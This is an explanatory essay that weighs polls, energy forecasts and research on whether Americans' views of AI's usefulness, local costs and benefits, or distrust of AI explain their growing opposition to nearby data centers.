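# Toy or essential infrastructure: how beliefs about AI's usefulness shape public support for building it

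## What is being built, and what the polls measure

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Most people meet it as a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The companies that make it need a great deal of computing power, so they are building data centers, buying chips and arranging new supplies of electricity. This build-out requires money, land, water, room on the power grid and the consent of councils, regulators and neighbors. In the United States, most people now tell pollsters they would oppose a data center near them. One explanation is that they do not find AI useful enough to put up with much for it. Another is that they are weighing local costs against local benefits and care little what the computers do. A third is that they distrust AI itself.

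### Data centers and the build-out

A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software. In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, lists the equipment inside as servers, storage, networking equipment, cooling, and batteries and generators for power cuts. The servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern facility. A traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts. A large one for AI can draw more than 100 megawatts, which the IEA says uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. The largest now under construction could use as much as 2 million households do.

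Data centers are older than generative AI and still do plenty of other work. AI companies use them to train models and to run them. Training takes thousands of chips working for weeks or months while the model is adjusted to fit a vast body of text, images or other data. Running the finished model means computing a fresh answer for each request, so this part of the load grows with use.

According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, and a simple text query typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same length of time. But making video, or having a model reason at length or work through a long job by itself, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text answer, and the big providers reported three times as many active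 users as a year before. Data centers' electricity use therefore keeps rising. It grew 17% overall in 2025 and 50% at data centers that focus on AI. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The 2030 figure would be about 3% of all electricity and slightly more than Japan uses today.

Even a three percent share can strain particular places, because data centers cluster and a company can open one in two or three years, while the power plants and lines to feed it usually take longer. The strain also falls heavily on the United States. *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026) puts data centers at roughly 4.4% of American electricity use, up from 1.9% in 2018. The IEA projects that their consumption per American will more than double between 2024 and 2030, to over 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year, or about a tenth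 of what a household uses.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up five companies' October 2026 plans and found as much as $828 billion of capital spending for the year. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet at most $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta at most $145 billion. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, could add $88 billion. By comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defense this fiscal year. Not all of the $828 billion is for AI (Amazon also builds warehouses), but AI is behind the growth. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that the four largest spenders spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

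### Toy or essential infrastructure

A toy here means something amusing that people could lose without disrupting anything else. Essential infrastructure, such as electricity, roads and running water, is something other activities depend on, so people would feel its absence. How often people use or think about something does not determine which it is, since many could give up a game they play every evening and few think about sewers.

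The IEA calls data centers "critical infrastructure" for training and running AI models. AI does need data centers, but a person's place on the scale from toy to essential infrastructure depends on whether they think hospitals, schools, offices or households need AI in the same way. Most people presumably fall somewhere between the ends, and the same person may place a homework chatbot far from a system that reads mammograms.

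### What "support" can mean

Arguments about the build-out often conflate three beliefs. Personal usefulness is a person's belief that AI helps them in their own life or work. (Economists measure something close to this in money as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.) Societal benefit is the belief that AI is, or will be, good for society or the country. Approval of construction can be local, meaning support for a data center near one's home, or national, meaning support for building more of them in the country. A student can rely on a chatbot every night and think it is bad for everyone, including herself. A retired nurse who has never used one can expect AI to cure diseases. A county commissioner may want the tax revenue from a data center and have no opinion about AI.

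"Support for AI investment" is no clearer. It can mean allowing private companies to build, which is mostly what pollsters ask about. It can also mean paying some of the cost, usually through higher electricity bills, or giving public money through tax breaks, grants or cheap power. People who support building are not necessarily willing to pay for it. The polling newsletter FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes a January 2026 poll by Public First for POLITICO, in which 37% supported a plan for a local data center and 28% opposed it. The pollsters then told the supporters that the project would raise household costs. At $5 a month, nearly a third of them changed their minds, which lowers support to about 25% of the sample. At $50, only a third still supported the plan, or about 12% of the sample.

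Polls cover public money less, though it appears among people's objections. In a survey for America Is All In (2026), a coalition that campaigns for climate policy, 24% ranked cheap electricity for data centers at working families' expense among their top three concerns.

All of this bears on the public's willingness to let an industry use shared resources such as electricity, water and land, which one might call social permission. Communities can formally withdraw that permission through a moratorium, a temporary legal stop on approving or building something. Gioino counted 69 American jurisdictions with a moratorium on data centers by May 2026.

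### Gallup's poll

*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) presents the polling company Gallup's first survey on the subject, a widely reported measure of local opposition. Between March 2 and 18, 2026, Gallup asked Americans how they would feel about a new data center "in your area to support artificial intelligence". It offered four answers, none of them neutral. Overall, 71% were opposed (48% strongly, 23% somewhat) and 27% were in favor (7% strongly, 20% somewhat).

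The same people answered a parallel question about a nuclear power plant, and 53% opposed one. Gallup has asked the nuclear question since 2001 and has never found more than 63% opposed. The comparison is more reliable than the 71% figure alone. Omitting a neutral answer raises both opposition and support, but it does so in both questions, so it cannot easily explain the 18-point gap. The cause of the gap is less certain, but Gioino suggests that neighbors see and hear a data center's effects immediately, while a nuclear accident feels remote and people have had decades to get used to the industry.

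A majority of every major demographic group opposed construction, and Gallup found no meaningful differences by age, race, education or income, or between urban and rural residents. Strong opposition varied more, at 56% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans, and 55% among women and 43% among men. Opposition differed much more between people who were worried about the environment and those who weren't (78% and 52%) than between people who were worried about the supply and price of energy and those who weren't (73% and 65%).

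In April, Gallup asked a separate web panel to explain in their own words why they supported or opposed building data centers. Half of opponents mentioned the resources data centers consume, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, about a fifth higher bills or other economic harm, and 16% pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself. Two-thirds of supporters mentioned economic benefits, and 55% mentioned jobs. Only small shares mentioned what AI might do for technology or for them personally. Few people on either side, then, gave AI's usefulness as a reason. It may still influence them, since people are often poor judges of what shapes their opinions, but this is a first hint that approving of construction and believing AI is useful are different things.

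### How wording moves the figures

Other pollsters found very different levels of opposition at about the same time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports 61% opposition in its latest survey, up 12 points from February and March 2026. Opposition was therefore 49% in roughly the weeks when Gallup found 71%. Annenberg lets people answer that they neither support nor oppose construction, and a quarter did so in the later survey.

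In June, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults a question nearly identical to Gallup's, but included "no opinion" as an answer. It found 65% opposed and less than 20% in support, so at least 15% chose "no opinion". Many Americans probably want that option. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that only three-quarters had heard of data centers, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported in June that few people claimed to know a lot about them.

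A neutral option does not fully explain why poll results differ, as two polls from late 2025 show. YouGov did the interviewing for both. In November, researchers at Harvard and MIT found 32% of 1,000 Americans opposed to a data center in their area and about 40% in favor, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). In December, a survey for Caltech found more than 60% of 2,247 registered voters opposed, according to Clark and Halsey's *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (2026).

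Both polls let people avoid taking sides, and somewhat more than a quarter did so in each. The polls differed among those who did take sides, with support at about 40% in one and below 15% in the other. They also asked very different questions. According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), the Harvard and MIT survey asked about a data center alongside a car factory, a warehouse and a petrochemical plant, and covered jobs and growth as well as prices and pollution. The Caltech respondents read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month before they gave their view of a "hyperscale" data center, the industry's word for the largest kind.

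Clark and Halsey ran an experiment inside their survey. A third of the respondents also read what else the water could do, such as fill 17 Olympic pools, and another third read a similar comparison for the electricity. These comparisons made little difference. But everyone saw the raw figures, so the experiment cannot show how those figures affected opinion.

The two polls also sampled different groups, adults in one and registered voters in the other. In a third poll, conducted on the same December days, Change Research asked 1,520 registered voters about construction in their local area and found 52% opposed and 36% in favor. Voters may well be more opposed than adults in general, but that alone would not bring support below 15%. The text about water and electricity is the most likely reason for the rest of the gap, though nobody has tested it directly. The mention of AI seems to matter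 less. In Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), half the questionnaires in an April survey described data centers as powering AI and half did not mention it. National opposition was 55% with the mention and 51% without, and local opposition barely differed.

The spread has not narrowed since. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reported that three-quarters of registered voters in an August 2026 Heatmap Pro poll opposed a data center near where they live. A survey released in September found 46% opposed and 26% in favor, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). Like the Harvard and MIT poll, it listed the data center among other projects, ten in all, and the data center still ranked last. Perhaps a list makes people judge it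 more as one development among several. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from November 23, falls in between.

With a range this wide, a single percentage is weak evidence of how many people object. Comparing answers to the same question, either for two kinds of building or on two dates, is more informative.

### How near is near

Distance also changes the answers. FiftyPlusOne compared questions from three pollsters, who asked about a data center "in their area", "in their community" and "within 10 miles of your home", and found that support fell as the building came closer. But the pollsters differ in more than how they described the distance. POLITICO asked about a data center even closer, within three miles, yet its *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports only 28% opposition in January, rising to 50% in October.

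Change Research offers a cleaner test because it asked about all three distances in each survey. The table shows the percentages of registered voters for and against. Net support is the percentage for minus the percentage against.

| Date | Across the country | In the local area | On property near home |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 65 for, 14 against | 51 for, 26 against | 37 for, 40 against |
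| December 2025 | 45 for, 42 against | 36 for, 52 against | 23 for, 64 against |
| April 2026 | about 36 for, 53 against | 25–26 for, 65 against | 17–18 for, 73–74 against |

Opposition rises by roughly ten points with each step closer to home, and in every survey net support is some 40 to 50 points lower near home than for the country. America Is All In found a smaller drop of 18 points in net support between data centers in general and one in the respondent's community. National net support in the Change Research surveys fell even more over time, from plus 51 to minus 17 in thirteen months. By April 2026, voters were less favorable toward data centers anywhere in the country than they had been a year earlier toward one beside their own homes.

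Most people answer these questions without a particular building in mind. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, according to a Pew count cited by Fortune (2026), but only 23% think there might be one near their home, including 8% who say they know for sure. Either many people have not noticed a data center nearby, or they do not consider five miles near.

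## The view that AI must prove useful to keep public permission

One explanation for the public's turn against data centers is that the industry has asked people for a great deal and given them little they value in return. Some technology executives and some of the industry's critics share this view. The executives think AI can keep public support by becoming more useful, while the critics think it has already had its chance to prove useful and wasted the electricity.

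### Nadella's warning

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella gave the best-known version of this view at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, had asked him how AI would spread across companies and countries. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), Nadella answered that people have been admiring AI in the abstract and need to do something useful with it. Otherwise, he said, "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to turn energy, a scarce resource, into tokens. (Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and produces, and companies measure and price AI use by the token.) He wanted AI to improve health and education, and to make the public sector more efficient and companies of every size more competitive.

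His examples were modest. A doctor who lets AI transcribe the visit, fill in the record and enter the billing code has more time for the patient. In early 2023, a farmer in rural India used a bot to ask about farm subsidies in a local language and had it complete a form. The farmer benefits from using AI directly, while the patient benefits without opening a chatbot and may not know that AI was involved.

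Nadella thinks such benefits depend on diffusion, or how widely people and organizations adopt AI. He wants a "ubiquitous grid of energy and tokens" that powers the rest of the economy as electricity does, which treats AI as essential infrastructure. Every firm then has to start using it, and workers have to learn how. Similarly, The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) reports his view that a telltale sign of a financial bubble in AI would be if only technology companies were benefiting.

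Nadella had already written in a blog post before Davos that AI needs real-world impact to have "societal permission", according to Business Chief's *Why Satya Nadella Wants a Rethink on How We Discuss AI*. TechSpot reports that the post came amid complaints about "slop", a term for low-quality AI output that Merriam-Webster named its 2025 word of the year.

By June, Nadella was putting more weight on who would gain. The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* describes a Wall Street Journal interview in which he said AI companies could not announce the end of white-collar jobs and also claim all the power for data centers. He added that the political system would not tolerate a future in which a few models captured all the value. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*, also reported that he objected to presenting AI as a way to eliminate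 jobs. At Davos, he had said AI would be a bubble unless its benefits spread more evenly, and now he was making that a condition of public permission as well. This condition is harder to meet than better outcomes alone, because a technology can raise a country's output while leaving many of its people worse off.

Microsoft has a stake in this argument. It is one of the largest builders of data centers, and The Next Web notes that it is selling cheaper models in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies Nadella was criticizing. Nadella also didn't specify how useful AI must be, so it is hard to say whether it is passing his test. In October, Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella*, judged that many people in business found AI useful but that it had not yet had a wider impact on society.

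### Data centers as highways

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favors new technology, considers data centers essential infrastructure. Its president, Daniel Castro, says in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) that "data centers are to AI what highways were to the automobile." He argues that both make a transformative technology useful at scale, and warns that a country that blocks data centers will lose investment and fall behind.

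Castro was commenting on the August survey of ten kinds of local development that Route Fifty reported. Americans in that survey viewed roads and data centers very differently. They supported a new road or highway in their community by 48% to 18%, a net 30 points in favor, but opposed data centers by a net 20 points. If a nearby plot had no other viable use, 49% would rather leave it empty, while 33% would put a data center on it.

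A defender of the usefulness view can easily explain the gap, since most people drive and know what a road is for. Most American families already owned a car when Congress funded the interstate highways in 1956. They also used the roads near their homes, whereas a chatbot works about equally well however far away its data center is. But the comparison also poses a problem for Castro, because city residents who drove every day still fought highways through their own neighborhoods in the 1960s, sometimes successfully.

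Castro and Nadella also differ on what comes first. Nadella thinks useful results earn the permission to use energy, while Castro thinks the country has to build first, because AI cannot become useful at scale without the buildings. If both are right, the industry needs the public's consent before it can deliver most of what would justify that consent, so it has to ask people to judge promised benefits.

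### The critics' version

Bill McKibben, a climate writer and activist, holds AI to the same standard as Nadella does and doubts it will pass. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, written around October 2025, he argues that AI has to do more than help children cheat on homework to deliver the productivity that investors expect. One of his examples of pointless output comes from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. He asks why viewers would watch a man eat a very hot chili pepper if they can't tell whether he is real.

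McKibben also questions whether the demand is real. He cites the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who recalls that the American coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Officials believed it, and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. McKibben says it is too early to be sure, but he thinks efficiency gains could make today's forecasts wrong too. The forecasts for 2030 may still prove too high, but efficiency gains have not stopped the growth so far. AI-focused data centers used far more electricity in 2025 than the year before, even though each task needed much less.

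Part of his complaint has little to do with usefulness. He suspects AI mainly serves to give the fossil fuel industry one last reason to expand, and he says solar power would be the cheap, clean and obvious way to run data centers if the country really had to build them. Someone who shares that worry might accept a solar-powered data center and reject a gas-powered one that did the same work.

PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) responded to Nadella with skepticism. It granted that automatic transcription is useful, including for some doctors, but worried that so many applications amounted to transcribing audio, summarizing text and fetching bits of code. That list was already incomplete, because Nadella had described at Davos agents that programmers could trust with an entire project. Models have improved a good deal since then.

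Critics often cite a 2025 finding from researchers linked to MIT, but accounts of it differ. McKibben writes that 95% of businesses reported no measurable increase in productivity. PC Gamer writes that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return", and Angelo (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet*, writes that 95% of generative AI pilot projects were failing. These are different claims, since a company can abandon one pilot and profit from another. Angelo also cites a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 56% said their companies were getting nothing out of AI and only 10% to 12% reported benefits to revenue or costs. The survey is better evidence of what companies had gained by about the start of 2026, but it is little guide to whether the public has benefited, since an employee who finishes a report an hour early benefits even if the employer's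 accounts never show it.

### How much energy a query uses

Many people have responded to the criticism that AI is wasteful by pointing out how little electricity a chatbot uses per answer. Transformer's *We’re getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* gives company figures of 0.0002 to 0.0003 kilowatt-hours and less than half a milliliter of water per query. An average American household uses about 30 kilowatt-hours and 400 liters a day, so sending 1,000 queries daily would add at most 1% to its electricity use and about 0.1% to its water use.

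Andy Masley, an independent researcher and writer, makes the same case in *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026). He estimates that it would take 200 to 1,000 prompts (presumably per day) to raise an average person's emissions and water use by 1%. He says the researcher behind the popular claim that one prompt uses a bottle of water no longer stands by it, and that current models probably use about a thirtieth as much. He compares a prompt to running a microwave for a few seconds, and says he would happily run one for a minute, which is what a whole conversation might come to, if the conversation was long and useful.

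He also responds to people who point out that AI uses more energy than other things they do online. He says a digital clock uses a million times as much power as an analog watch, but nobody worries about buying one because both amounts are tiny.

This is a good reply to someone who feels guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe. It is a weaker reply to McKibben, because his example was video, which needs far more electricity than a text answer. And people near a proposed data center face the combined demand of millions of users, however little each one adds.

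Transformer accepts that AI's total energy use matters more than the energy used by a single query, and compares that total with other growing uses of electricity. On the forecasts it cites, air conditioning will add 697 terawatt-hours to world electricity demand by 2030, and electric vehicles will add 854. The IEA's newer forecast has all data centers adding 465 between 2025 and 2030, still less than either. But people already believe they need to stay cool and get around, and Transformer ends its article by asking whether anyone can convince them that AI is similarly essential. Total energy use therefore cannot settle whether AI is wasteful unless people also have some idea of what they get in return.

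### Toys that grow up

Technology investors have long told people who see little use in a new technology that the next big thing starts out looking like a toy. Early personal computers, for instance, appealed mainly to hobbyists. On this view, silly videos and homework help are early uses of an important technology, and the public should be patient.

Most inventions that look like toys never become essential, but people remember the ones that do. Even if every essential technology once looked like a toy, a given toy may have little chance of becoming essential. If 1,000 inventions look like toys and five become essential, the chance is half a percent. What AI already does in hospitals, offices and laboratories would be better evidence of its usefulness, and would make the comparison with past inventions unnecessary.

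The saying also leaves out what the public gives up while it waits for a technology to prove useful. Hobbyists bought their own computers and kept them in their garages. They did not need new power plants or a neighbor's consent, so the public gave up almost nothing. But AI companies are asking for shared resources while many people still think AI is a toy.

### The argument in steps

Nadella and the critics never set out their shared reasoning formally, but it goes roughly like this:

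1. People weigh the benefits of AI against the burdens of the build-out.
2. At present they see small benefits.
3. If they experience larger benefits, they will support the build-out more.

AI companies can therefore win support by making AI more useful in ways people notice. Critics such as McKibben accept that AI's benefits should be weighed against its drawbacks, but doubt that the larger benefits will come. Nadella is confident that they will if companies and governments use AI widely enough.

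Both camps assume that people weigh AI's benefits when they judge a data center, and this is the assumption that most needs evidence. Hardly anyone in Gallup's survey gave AI's usefulness as a reason for or against construction. To weigh it, people would have to connect the chatbot on their phone with the data center near their town, and many may never do so.

They would also have to believe that another data center would add something of value. A person can value AI highly and still see no need for more data centers, because the chatbot already works. Users have little way of judging what additional capacity would add. The patient in Nadella's example, who has a more attentive doctor, cannot tell whether one more data center in Virginia would make the doctor more attentive still.

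People may also support AI for benefits they expect rather than benefits they have experienced. A retired nurse may support the build-out today because she expects AI to cure diseases. If the cures are slow to arrive, she could turn against the build-out even as she uses AI more herself.

### Risk and benefit: Starr and his critics

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more danger people accept from things that benefit them. He treated accident records as evidence of the trade-offs that society had already made, a method known as revealed preferences. For each activity, such as driving or flying, he estimated the risk of death and the benefit in money, then looked for a relationship between the two.

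Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote what he found. Accepted risk, R, rose very roughly with the third power of the benefit, B:

R ∝ B³

If that were right, doubling the benefit of a technology would lead people to accept eight times the risk. Starr also found that the public would accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, about 1,000 times as great as the risks imposed on it, such as those from electric power.

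The second finding is less encouraging for data centers, because people choose whether to open a chatbot but not whether a neighbor sells a field to a developer. Together, Starr's two rules imply that an imposed activity would need ten times the benefit of a voluntary one before people accepted the same risk, because ten cubed is 1,000.

These numbers are unreliable. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's data, they found that accepted risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary risks and about six for involuntary ones, the latter from only three usable points. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5 in one case and 64 in the other. Starr's estimates of benefit were just as unreliable. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would disappear without it, but Otway and Cohen showed that the value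 of the utilities' output suggested $100 at most. Estimates of AI's value face the same problem, since what a service earns can be far below what people would lose without it.

In a 1970 letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, Starr called his analysis approximate and exploratory, and said he had set out to describe society's past trade-offs without recommending any. He also counted only deaths. The usual complaints about data centers concern water, noise and electricity bills, so his rule applies to them at best by analogy.

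In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption behind Starr's method, that people are content with the risks they live with. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought current risks were too high, and their ratings of those risks had little systematic relationship to their ratings of benefit. But they were willing to accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. Whether people take on a risk voluntarily, among other qualities of the risk, also helped predict this trade-off.

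The study covered a small and unusual group, but it offers some support for the claim that people weigh benefits against burdens, at least when a researcher asks them to. It also gives reason not to assume that people accept whatever has been built, since a town with a data center may have consented to it or may have opposed it and failed to stop it.

### Why people adopt a tool

Later research deals with usefulness more directly. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) asked why people use some computer programs and not others. He developed two six-item questionnaires, one on how useful people found a program and one on how easy they found it to use, and tested them in two studies with 152 users and four programs. He defined usefulness narrowly, as the degree to which a person believes a system would improve their job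 performance (*Technology Acceptance Model*).

How useful people found a program correlated at 0.63 with how much they said they used it and at 0.85 with how much they predicted they would use it, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlations for ease of use were lower, at 0.45 and 0.59. People will apparently put up with an awkward program if it helps them enough. However, users reported both their opinions of the program and their use of it, which may have inflated the correlations.

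Davis gives AI companies good reason to expect that more useful products will attract more users, but he does not show that those users will accept a data center nearby. In his studies, the person who struggled with the program also got work done with it, and could stop using it at any time. Someone who lives beside a data center bears a burden for the benefit of users everywhere and cannot shut it down. Davis uses "acceptance" to mean adoption, while the argument about data centers uses it to mean consent, so his findings alone do not establish that usefulness leads to consent.

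### Three predictions

If the usefulness view is right, people who use AI should accept data centers more than people who don't. Acceptance should be highest among users who say AI helps them, since some people use it only because their employer insists. A simple comparison could mislead, because users and non-users also differ in age, income and general attitude to technology. It would count against the view if users and non-users who were otherwise alike accepted data centers equally.

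Naming a purpose people value should also raise support. A pollster can tell a random half of respondents that a data center will help hospitals find cancers earlier and tell the other half nothing. This is a cleaner test because chance alone decides who hears about the purpose, but it measures the effect of a promise, while Nadella's argument is about benefits people experience. Respondents may also doubt the developer's promise, or like the hospital without caring about the AI.

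Finally, if the view is right, support should grow as use grows. This prediction is closest to what the executives are counting on, and it is the hardest to test because electricity prices, news coverage and politics change at the same time. The early signs are against it, since national support for data centers has fallen steeply while the number of people using AI has risen sharply.

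## The view that local costs and benefits decide

A second explanation is that people judge a data center by its local costs and benefits, and that their views of AI matter little. Suppose a company wants to build one outside a town. If the town agrees, its residents get some tax revenue and jobs, along with noise, construction traffic and perhaps higher electricity bills. If it refuses, the company builds somewhere else and the residents' chatbots work as well as before.

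Let A be whatever AI is worth to a resident, B the local benefits of the building and C its local costs. Agreeing leaves the resident with A + B − C, and refusing leaves A. The difference is B − C, so the value of AI drops out of the decision. A town full of people who rely on ChatGPT could sensibly vote no, and a town full of skeptics could vote yes. (If every town refused, users would eventually notice, but no single town decides that.)

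The town of Jay, Maine, agreed to a data center, and it didn't need to admire AI to want a new use for an empty mill. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that the mill closed in 2023 after an accident, and the town struggled to find another use for the site until a data center company signed on. The governor later vetoed a statewide moratorium on large data centers, saying she would have signed it with an exemption for Jay.

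Masley, who also defends chatbots against the charge of wasting energy, made the fullest case for this view in August 2026. He thinks commentators across the political spectrum have decided that the backlash is secretly about their own cause, when people mostly mean what they say about water and bills. His best evidence is how quickly opposition grew. Registered voters in a Heatmap poll split evenly on a nearby data center in August 2025, but by May 2026, 71% were opposed and 21% in favor. Yet the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has hardly moved since about the time ChatGPT came out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center likewise found that broad views of AI stayed stable while local opposition rose. Dislike of AI could still be a cause, because even a long-standing dislike could start to affect support for data centers once people learn what the buildings are for.

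Masley attributes the change to years of news stories about data centers' use of water and power, some of them wrong. He traces one circulating claim, that data centers have raised electricity bills by 267%, to the wholesale price at a single point on the New York grid, near a nuclear plant that had recently closed. The local view therefore concerns the costs people believe data centers impose, which may differ from the actual costs. People may be partly right about bills. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) cites a consultancy's finding that data centers had not yet raised electricity prices nationally but were linked to higher prices on the large grid that serves parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic.

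Masley warns that he could be "getting this one pretty wrong" and that his conclusion suits him, since he spends much of his time correcting such claims.

### What residents bring up

Transcripts of council and planning meetings record what people say when a decision is at stake. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states and found 1,707 that discussed data centers. The share of meetings that discussed them rose from less than 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% by the spring of 2026. The researchers labeled 128 passages by hand for topic, speaker and tone, then had a language model label the rest, about 10,000 in all.

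Land use, electricity, water and other utilities were among the most common topics, each appearing in roughly 25% to 40% of the discussions. Jobs and taxes appeared in 20% to 30%, and noise and traffic in 10% to 15%. Speakers were most favorable when they talked about economic development and most hostile when they talked about air quality. Positive discussion exceeded negative by nearly 25 percentage points where only officials spoke, but negative exceeded positive by about 60 points where members of the public did most of the talking. This gap is roughly what we would expect if local costs and benefits decide support, since officials have to balance a budget and residents have to live beside the building.

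The transcripts are weaker evidence that residents have nothing against AI. The researchers gave the model a fixed list of topics that did not include opinions of AI. Planning boards also generally have to base their decisions on issues such as land use and noise, so residents who hate AI have good reason to raise those issues instead.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar limitation, because none of the reasons it offered for supporting or opposing a data center concerned AI itself. In March, 65% of 1,397 adults opposed an AI data center in their community and 24% supported one. When interviewers read the opponents three possible reasons, 72% said electricity costs applied, 64% water use and 41% noise. Supporters heard a different list, and 77% said job creation was a reason, 53% tax revenue and 47% the chance of becoming a tech hub.

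In a June survey, University of Virginia researchers asked people how much five factors had influenced their judgment: local quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and AI development. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents had considered all five. But when the same people explained their views in their own words, opponents wrote mostly about water, resources and the environment, and supporters about jobs, community and the future. Answers to Gallup's open question followed a similar pattern. Masley estimates that between 14% and 27% of the opponents Gallup surveyed mentioned AI, depending on how much two of Gallup's categories overlap. People evidently accept AI as one of their reasons when someone suggests it, but most don't raise it themselves.

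People also think of costs more readily than benefits. In *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 people what they would consider if a company proposed a data center in their community. Of those, 59% said higher energy or water prices and 50% said environmental harm, while 27% said jobs and 27% said tax revenue.

Online complaints are less constrained than testimony at a hearing. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers, with more than 100,000 comments. A language model classed 31% of the posts as opposed, 12% as in favor and the rest as taking no side. It also generated a sentence or two explaining each classification, and the researchers used these explanations to group the opposed posts. About 43% concerned water and power use, and another 34% concerned how officials and developers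 had chosen the site, often with complaints of secrecy. Smaller groups called for a pause in construction or asked who would profit and who would pay.

One post described a proposed 800-megawatt data center in Independence, Missouri, as adding a "new city" of energy demand. It would use nearly five times as much power as all of Independence's homes, businesses and public buildings. A writer in New Brunswick, Canada, complained that the province was courting a 400-megawatt data center while telling residents they were "on the brink of rolling blackouts". Another writer had read about the promised jobs but understood that much of the operating cost would be "pushed onto the residents". One commenter told the companies to "build your own energy infra then". Another objected that "we can't opt out of AI" when searching, shopping or working. That complaint is about the technology itself and would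 apply wherever the data centers were built.

The 43% is less informative than it looks. The researchers had told the model to class a post as opposed if it raised concerns about water, electricity, cost or health, so those concerns were bound to be common among opposed posts. Reddit's users are also younger than the public, and many of the posts only shared news. Only 12 of the favorable posts were clear enough to group. Their titles mention investment, solar panels and waste heat that warmed a swimming pool in Devon, but not what AI does for its users.

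Local costs and benefits explain complaints about secrecy less well, because residents can resent a deal made in secret even if its terms are good. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters, found that 77% were concerned about data center agreements negotiated without public input. ARI is an advocacy group, and its question included the phrase "sidelining voters who deserve a say", which invites agreement. Still, the industry would be unwise to dismiss the complaint if it wants the public's consent.

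### The Harvard and MIT poll

Lists of reasons show little about how people combine them. To study this, Stephen Ansolabehere, the political scientist who directed the Harvard and MIT survey of November 2025, asked 1,000 Americans how a large data center in their area would affect several aspects of local life. He then compared their answers with their support for building one.

Ansolabehere said of the respondents, "They are seeing a trade-off." According to the Salata Institute, 66% thought a data center would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, while only 8% expected a fall in either. But nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs, and almost as many expected economic growth, so at least three in ten must have expected both higher prices and long-term jobs.

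People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. The estimated strength of this link fell by about half once Ansolabehere accounted for the other beliefs.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people expect higher bills and 100 expect lower bills, and those who expect higher bills also tend to expect life in the community to get worse. The table gives the number of people in each group and the share who support the data center.

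| | Expect life to get worse | Do not expect life to get worse | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect higher bills | 80 people, 20% support | 20 people, 50% support | 26% support |
| Expect lower bills | 20 people, 38% support | 80 people, 68% support | 62% support |

The last column shows a gap of 36 points, but within either of the other columns, where people agree about life in the community, the gap is 18. The other 18 points appeared only because the people who worried about bills were mostly the same people who worried about life in the community. A regression makes this kind of comparison for many beliefs at once, estimating how much support differs between people who disagree on one belief and share the rest.

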